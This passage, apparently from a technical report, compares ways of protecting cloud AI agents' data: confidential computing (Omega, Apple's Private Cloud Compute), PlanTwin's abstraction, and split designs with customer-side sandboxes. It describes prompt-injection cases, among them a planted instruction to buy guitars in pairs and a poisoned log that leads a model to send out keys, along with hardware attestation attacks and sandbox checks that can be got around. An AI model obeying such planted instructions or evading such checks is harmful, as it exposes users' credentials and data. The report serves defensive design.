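- Level 0 runs a small monitor, which measures the other software as it starts and decides what memory the lower levels may use.
- Level 1 runs the platform and the orchestrator, which start agents, store their data and check their requests.
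- Level 2 runs the agents and the model, which cannot access the memory of levels 0 and 1.

This is the separation of harness from generated code again, inside a machine that the operator cannot read.

Omega uses NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to extend the protection to the model. The confidential machine and the GPU verify each other's identity and then encrypt everything they exchange. Omega can do this because it hosts its own copy of a model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. If an agent in the same machine called a commercial model over the internet, Omega would not protect its prompts once they reached the company running that model.

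#### Attestation and policy checks

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, so Omega measures them once and reuses the results. For each request it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, which adds about 0.2 seconds, and combines these with the stored measurements in one signed report. Bodea and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to prove that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega machine computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are genuine.

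Attestation does not limit what an agent does, so the orchestrator also checks every tool call and every message to another agent. A policy can restrict which servers and functions an agent uses, what arguments it passes and how often it calls a function. In one test, a user asked for a guitar, and the agent read a planted instruction that guitars must always come in pairs. A policy that allowed `buy_item` to run only once blocked the second purchase. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time.

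The orchestrator records each action and policy decision in an encrypted log, and a counter shows whether someone has replaced the log with an older version. The operator can therefore store the log but can't read it or alter it unnoticed. In an ordinary cloud service, the customer has to trust the operator's copy.

#### What the tests showed

Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second. Each agent turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% more than with ordinary containers.

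The researchers tested five kinds of attack, with 20 user prompts each, on OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, another model with downloadable weights. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them. This shows that the orchestrator enforces its rules reliably, but not that a customer would think of the right rules, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that block them. In the fifth attack, a planted instruction adds money to a payment, and the policy asks the user to confirm. People who approve nearly every request, as Claude Code's users did, might approve this one.

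Blocking an attack also didn't always let the model complete its task. The model chose the correct tool call for 99% of prompts normally, 71% after planted instructions, and 81% with the policies on.

None of these attack results depended on encrypted memory, since the same checks would work in an ordinary virtual machine. The prototype also lacked the three privilege levels and the measured startup, so the researchers only estimated their overhead, which they expect to be tiny. The tests therefore support the policy checks and running many agents on one machine, but the isolation between the three levels remains untested.

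### Attacks on the protective hardware

Omega's design does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or side channels. Other researchers have shown that side channels can expose users' prompts and that physical attacks are cheaper than many people had assumed.

Two months before Omega appeared, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), as this kind of protected hardware is called. They put a device between a server's processor and memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover keys. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost under $1,000, and some of the keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, the researchers could also run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs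 without protection while the attestation checks still passed.

The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider such attacks outside what their hardware is meant to stop, so customers have to rely on the operator to physically secure the servers.

Another attack, TDXRay, works from the host's software and targets the tokenizer, which converts a prompt into tokens by looking them up in a table. Intel's TDX encrypts the table, but the host can still observe which parts of it the program reads. According to *OTRO* (2026), TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts this way with more than 90% similarity across several families of models. As a defense, *OTRO* proposes a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the prompt.

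The most damaging result for attestation came in May 2026. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, called Milan, derive their signing keys. AMD had protected the stored secret from being read but not from being changed, so they could change it and work out its value from the effects. An operator with the secret could forge a valid attestation report for any version of the chip's firmware. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the secret and error checks that the chip was designed to have but did not use. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so a customer can presumably refuse reports from Milan chips. Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a later generation of chips.

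Confidential computing protects much better against a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor, or an administrator who cannot enter the data centre, than against the operating company itself, because the company controls the host software, the firmware updates and the building.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's service for running AI models on private data tries to protect users from the operator as well. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, says that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, may see the data, and that the servers must not keep it after replying. Apple at first ran the service only on its own chips in its own data centres, but in June 2026 it announced an extension to Google's cloud for harder tasks, including tool use.

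Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone and treats all the software, from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application, as part of the trusted computing base. Omega and SEV-SNP shrink that base by assuming the host is hostile, whereas Apple enlarges it and promises that outside researchers can inspect all of it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Google built an open-source version of the host software with Apple for this purpose.

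Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and nobody can change past entries without being detected. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, which should make a stolen attestation key from one vendor harder to exploit. Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. Users still depend on Apple to approve the right software, though researchers can check published copies for a bad version.

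The protections were incomplete at launch. Apple said they would increase through a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that they were still being expanded, with an updated security guide due later that year.

Private Cloud Compute suits single requests because the server can delete all the data afterwards. A cloud agent that works for hours needs a session log to recover from a crash, and may need credentials too. The system can encrypt this data, as Omega does, but it still has to retain it.

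### What an agent has to disclose

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, expects the extended service to keep Apple and Google from reading users' data during processing. But he doubts it will make agents private, because an agent has to communicate with others to be useful.

Green imagines an agent that plans a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to learn when the guests are free and that one of them has an allergy. To find a restaurant, it then has to query a search engine or another AI model. An easy way to get a good answer is to send a long list of facts about the guests and the meeting. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the search company would still learn what was in the messages.

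A careful agent could send a narrower query, such as a request for a table for six with certain dishes excluded. Green accepts that the leak depends on how cautious the agent is, but then the user's privacy depends on the model's judgement. Omega's rules could restrict which search service the agent uses, but they could hardly filter out unnecessary facts from a free-text query.

Strangers are also a problem, because they can email the user planted instructions and the agent can send messages out. Green's last concern is governments and the companies that design the agents. A few changes to an agent's prompt could make it report suspicious behaviour, and attestation would still accurately confirm that the approved software was running. Green thinks only law, politics and corporate incentives can protect users from this.

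Green calls the provider "a very small piece" of the problem. That is fair for a personal assistant that deals with many outsiders, but less so for a company agent that works offline on the company's own code. In that case, the operator may be the only outside party that sees the data, so confidential computing removes a large part of the exposure.

### PlanTwin sends the model a description

In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how little a cloud model needs to see to plan a task. Their system keeps the files on the user's side and sends the model an abstract description of them. To build this description, a local program identifies what each file is, removes names and secrets, replaces exact values with broad categories such as "small" or "recent", and then puts the result in a fixed format with no free text.

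If a developer asks for a security review of a login module and a comparison with the payment module, the cloud model sees two code files labelled "authentication module" and "payment module", an object that contains secrets, and the links between them. It replies with a plan made of approved operations, such as auditing one object or comparing two. A local gatekeeper checks each operation, runs it on the real files and cleans the result before returning it.

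Details that are harmless alone can together identify a file, so the gatekeeper gives each object a disclosure budget. Each detail has a weight, such as 0.5 for the type of file, 2 for its role and 3 for a link to another object. If *B* is the total weight already disclosed about an object, Δ the weight of the new details and *τ* the limit, the gatekeeper refuses any request for which *B* + Δ > *τ*. Without budgets, an attacker who knew the candidate files picked the described file out of 15 in 94.1% of trials.

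Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks. Their plan score measures how closely a plan's operations match the expected ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| What the cloud model receives | Plan score, Kimi K2.5 | Plan score, Gemini 3 Flash | Sensitive items sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | 0.843 | 0.832 | All |
| Files with recognised secrets removed | 0.887 | 0.861 | 16.5% |
| PlanTwin's description | 0.808 | 0.689 | None |
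| Nothing (best small local model) | 0.567 | 0.567 | None |

The fixed format largely guarantees the zero in the table because it has no field that could hold a password. Turning off the step that removes secrets did not change the zero. Kimi K2.5 showed no statistically significant loss of quality, but Gemini 3 Flash did clearly worse than with raw files. In long sessions, where the budgets carried over across 58 tasks, the average plan score barely fell, but the score for coding tasks dropped from 0.753 to 0.520 as the gatekeeper withheld more details.

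The scores measure plans, not finished work, which matters because PlanTwin leaves close reading to local programs. A cloud model can plan a security audit of a login module without seeing it, but a local program has to find the flaw. The agent investigating the billing service would have the same difficulty, since the useful evidence is in the exact text of the log. PlanTwin suits tasks where choosing the steps is hard but each step is routine. It also keeps instructions planted in the files from reaching the cloud model directly, though they could still mislead the local program that labels the files.

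### From attested code to trustworthy behaviour

A valid attestation report does not mean the agent will behave well. Suppose the agent investigating the billing service runs in a confidential machine whose report passes every check. The operator cannot read the machine's memory, but the log still contains the planted comment, and the model may still write the script that sends out the keys. If it does, and no network rule blocks the script, the attacker gets the keys without reading the machine's memory, and a new report would show the same measurement as before.

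The measurement stays the same because it covers only what the machine loads at launch. Asad and colleagues note that it leaves out code the machine downloads later, which includes an agent's scripts and packages. Omega also measures the model's weights and each input, but this only records which model received which text, not whether its response was wise. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", since a program with a hidden back door also has a valid measurement. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that protected hardware runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

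Attestation is more useful for the software around the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a developer puts a private agent inside a public program that applies a safety check to the agent's inputs and outputs. With each answer, users receive a signed report that proves the published check ran. They learn nothing about the agent itself, and the check may still miss a harmful answer.

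Attestation gives stronger grounds for trusting a harness or a credential broker than an agent as a whole, because people can inspect ordinary software and attestation then proves that the inspected version is the one running. A customer could release its keys only to a broker with the right measurement, so that the operator could not substitute another. The customer would need access to the broker's code or a reviewer it trusts, and someone would have to repeat the review whenever the code changes. Popular harnesses change thousands of times a year, and each new version has a new measurement. From the measurement alone, a customer can tell that the program has changed, but not whether the new version still enforces the old rules.

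## Keeping the agent loop in the cloud and the tools on the customer's side

A split design runs the agent loop on the provider's servers and the tools on machines the customer controls, which keeps much of the data off the provider's servers. Confidential computing instead leaves the whole agent on those servers and tries to hide the data there. Separating the harness from the sandbox makes the split possible, because a harness that only sends commands and receives results can work with a sandbox anywhere.

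The customer starts a small program on its own machine. Anthropic and Cursor call this program a worker, and OpenAI calls it an executor. It opens a connection to the provider, and the harness sends tool calls over that connection. The program runs them and, as Cursor explains, returns the results for the model's next turn.

A fully hosted agent can reach private systems too. Cursor's managed agents can connect to a company database through a private-network client such as Tailscale, but their commands run in Cursor's virtual machines. Cursor's *My Machines* recommends managed agents for most teams, including those that need private networks. With a local agent, the harness that acts on the model's replies runs on the user's machine, though the agent may send every prompt to a hosted model.

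| Arrangement | Agent loop | Shell commands and files | What enters the private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent with a private connection | Provider | Provider's virtual machine | Connections from that virtual machine |
| Split design | Provider | Customer's machine | Tool calls from the provider's harness |
| Local agent with a hosted model | User's machine | User's machine | The model's replies |

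### Workers, tunnels and executors

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels. At the end of November, the sandboxes were still in beta, and the tunnels were still a research preview that Anthropic may change or withdraw at any time.

According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, each new session joins a queue. The customer's worker claims the session, downloads the agent's skills and memory files, runs each tool call that Claude requests, and posts the result back. An MCP tunnel lets Anthropic call an MCP server inside the customer's network without changing where the sandbox runs. A company can use self-hosted sandboxes, MCP tunnels, or both.

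OpenAI offers a similar arrangement through its Agents API, which is in public beta according to *OpenAI Agents API*, a guide by Blaxel, which rents out sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the executor registers with a restricted key and then receives commands over a connection that stays open.

Hostile code can read this key but gains little by impersonating the executor in its own session, because it already runs where the real commands run. The key may be more useful against the owner's other sessions if the attacker also learns their environment numbers. Anthropic's equivalent key lets its holder claim work from one environment's queue and submit results to that environment's sessions. If several users share the queue, an attacker with the key could presumably take another user's work or send the model false results. Anthropic therefore suggests that customers who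 run untrusted code create a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary.

The customer's side can also be another company's cloud. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes running the sandboxes in the customer's Cloudflare account, where a proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests. The customer doesn't have to build a sandbox but must then trust two operators.

### A database query, hop by hop

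Suppose an employee asks a hosted agent which payments failed on Tuesday. The payments database is inside the company's network, behind an MCP server that offers one function, `failed_payments(date)`. Anthropic reaches the server through an MCP tunnel. For the tunnel, the company runs Cloudflare's `cloudflared` connector and a proxy supplied by Anthropic.

| Hop | What crosses | Who can read it | Who enforces policy | Which log records it |
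|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's application to harness | The question | Company and Anthropic | Anthropic, which checks the application's key | Session log at Anthropic |
| Harness to model and back | The conversation, then a request for `failed_payments` | Anthropic | Harness, under the customer's permission settings | Session log at Anthropic |
| Anthropic to the company's proxy | The encrypted request | Nobody in between | Anthropic, which uses only tunnels the company owns | Connector's log at the company |
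| Proxy to MCP server | The readable request and an access token | Company | Proxy checks the server's address, and the server checks the token | Proxy's log, and the server's if it keeps one |
| MCP server to database | A database query and the password | Company | Database, through the account's permissions | Database's audit log, if switched on |
| Database back to the model | The failed payments | Company, then Anthropic | MCP server, if it filters its replies | Session log at Anthropic |

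On the third hop, the request crosses Cloudflare's network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* explains that Cloudflare cannot read it, because only the customer holds the private key that decrypts it. Cloudflare does learn the connector's internet address, the timing and size of the traffic, and the tunnel's name. The proxy is the first place inside the company's network where anyone can read the request.

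The proxy checks where a request is going but not whether the request is reasonable. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* calls the list of allowed addresses the proxy's main defence against requests that would reach other internal machines, and advises customers to keep it as narrow as possible. The tunnel does not log in to the MCP server, so if the server requires no token, any traffic through the tunnel can use every function the server offers. If the whole team shares one token, the server cannot distinguish a junior employee's request from a manager's.

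The database password never leaves the company, but the token for the MCP server does, because Anthropic keeps it in its vault and has to present it to the server. A company can avoid this by serving the function from its own worker, without a tunnel. The token then stays inside the company, but the function runs with the worker's permissions, so the company itself has to keep the token away from the agent's shell commands.

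The company can also compare its database's own record of queries with the session log and investigate any query that appears in only one of them. With a fully hosted agent that works on a copy of the data, the company has only the provider's account of what the agent read. According to Anthropic, if the proxy logged nothing for a request, the request never entered the network.

Companies have to collect records of individual requests themselves. OpenAI's tunnel client runs inside the customer's network and fetches requests from a queue. According to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, ChatGPT's compliance log records that someone used the app but not the individual transport requests. Raw logging of web requests is off by default, so the MCP server may need its own log of who requested what.

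### What leaves anyway

Anthropic's announcement promised that files and repositories would not leave the customer's perimeter. The stored copies stay there, but the text the agent reads does leave. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which describes a similar option for its coding agent, says that tool results, including any code Claude reads, go to Anthropic, which also stores the session transcript. Vonk (2026) observes in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that an allowlist limits where an agent can connect, not what reaches the model.

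The split therefore reduces how much data the provider receives. If an agent opens ten files in a repository of ten thousand, the provider receives only those ten. In the payments example, it receives only Tuesday's failures. A function that returned only the number of failures for each bank would reveal even less. The split helps little when the agent has to read nearly everything, for example to summarise a folder of contracts.

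Some customers with the strictest data rules cannot use this arrangement. Under a zero data retention agreement, which is available to some customers, Anthropic does not keep their requests after answering them. Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes does not qualify for zero data retention because Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. It also does not qualify for use under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Organisations that use zero data retention cannot use Claude Code's self-hosted environments either.

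Anthropic responded to part of this with a private beta, described in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), in which the customer also runs the harness and stores the credentials and session history. Zero data retention can then cover the model requests. The design is no longer split, since the customer now runs the loop too, but the model still runs at a provider, which receives every tool result. Vonk, who read the documentation but did not run the software, points out that the customer also becomes responsible for updates, logging and deletion, and that the server never removes old sessions automatically.

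### Isolation becomes the customer's job

With a fully hosted agent, the provider chooses the virtual machine, patches it and destroys it after use. With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic's responsibility ends at the sandbox boundary. The customer has to harden the image the sandbox starts from, restrict the sandbox's network access, and isolate each tool's processes from the others. Anthropic does not inspect the image and would not notice if someone had tampered with it.

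The simplest setup provides little isolation. In Anthropic's introductory example, the customer starts a worker on an ordinary Linux or Mac computer, and the agent's commands run there with the permissions of whoever started the worker. The example does not use a separate kernel to isolate those commands from the computer. Claude Code's runners can serve several sessions, each with its own copy of the repository. Anthropic says this keeps developers' work isolated, but separate copies do not stop a program in one session from opening another session's files if both run under the same account.

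An agent's job may run without a sandbox even if the customer has installed one. GitLab's agent platform can run jobs on a customer's own machines, inside a restricted process. GitLab says that if the machine lacks the software or permissions the sandbox needs, the job runs without it and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. The check behind this setting looks for a program with the right name, and a customer's own image or setup script can supply a different program under that name.

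Read-only memory has a smaller version of the same gap. Anthropic's servers reject changes to a read-only memory store, and the worker's editing tools refuse to make them. But a shell command can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and later steps in that session will read the altered copy until the stored memory changes. To prevent this, the customer has to disable the shell and any custom tool that writes files there.

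### A path into the private network

Providers describe these connections as outbound-only because the worker opens them from inside the company's firewall. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* specifies that the term describes the connection, and that requests travel inward over it. A firewall that blocks every incoming connection will therefore not block a command that arrives over a connection the worker opened.

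If the agent reads the poisoned log from the billing example, the model may issue a command to run the planted script, wherever the sandbox is. A fully hosted agent runs the script on a provider machine that has no route to the company's network unless someone created one. In the split design, the script runs inside that network and may reach internal services that trust any machine there. An attacker who took over the provider's harness could also run commands inside the company's network, without having to mislead the model.

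With a narrow MCP server and no self-hosted sandbox, the misled model can only call `failed_payments` with a different date. The call might return payments the model doesn't need, but the model cannot start a program on the company's network. OpenAI's tunnel client can similarly restrict calls to internal web services to the destinations and methods the customer lists.

A customer who blocks outgoing connections must still let OpenAI's executor reach `api.openai.com` to register, and code in the same environment can presumably reach that address too. As with Cowork's approved domain, the customer needs either a proxy that also checks which key a request carries or a separate connection for the executor that the agent's code can't use.

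#### When the customer's side is a laptop

These risks are hardest to limit on a laptop, which holds its owner's files and logins. Cursor's My Machines lets a cloud agent run commands, edit files and operate a browser on a laptop, and OpenAI's executor can also run on one. Cursor says that credentials on the machine stay there, which means that Cursor does not store them, but the agent's commands may still be able to read them. Manus, a cloud agent that works in folders the user has authorised, lets the user choose between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow", and suggests the latter for trusted tasks.

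*Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine*, from the research-agent company Brightwave, describes a more careful design. A separate program on the laptop, the host broker, checks each of the agent's requests against permissions the user has granted. The agent's requests and the user's decisions use separate channels, so a misled agent can ask for a folder but cannot approve its own request.

Choosing a folder lets the agent read it and add new files, but not overwrite existing ones. Shell commands need separate consent, and they run in an operating-system sandbox without network access. If that sandbox cannot start, the broker refuses the command, whereas GitLab runs it by default. The broker also records each change before making it, and does not make the change if it cannot save the record.

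Brightwave's account describes its own product and reports no attack tests. The design also depends on the desktop app to pass along the user's decisions. Brightwave says the app contains no security logic, but the broker relies on it to report a choice only when a person has made one. An attacker who took over the app could therefore presumably forge a folder permission. A stricter broker would collect the user's choice itself.

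### When the split is safer than full hosting

The split design is safer only if the customer's sandbox is at least as strong as the provider's and the network around it gives little away. In practice, that requires:

- A disposable machine for each session, with its own kernel if it runs code that strangers could influence.
- A network segment from which that machine can reach the few services the task needs, and no others. Internal services must demand a login even from machines on the inside.
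- A filter outside the machine that limits outgoing connections, including those to the provider.
- Credentials in a broker on the company's side, and database accounts that can read only what the task needs.
- Staff who patch the worker, compare its logs with the provider's, and can disconnect it quickly.

A company that already runs untrusted build jobs this way has most of these parts, and can keep its source code and internal tools on its own network with modest extra work. A company with an open internal network would do better with a hosted sandbox. Anthropic strongly recommends its hosted version of Claude Code to most enterprises. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells hosting, but the list of duties supports the recommendation.

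Answering the payments question does not require a self-hosted sandbox. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes agents that run with no environment, so they have no shell or files, and call remote tools directly. If a tunnel connects such an agent to one carefully written function, the database and its password stay at the company, and no generated code runs on the company's network. The worker inside the network is for tasks such as building private software, where the agent has to run code next to the systems it works on.
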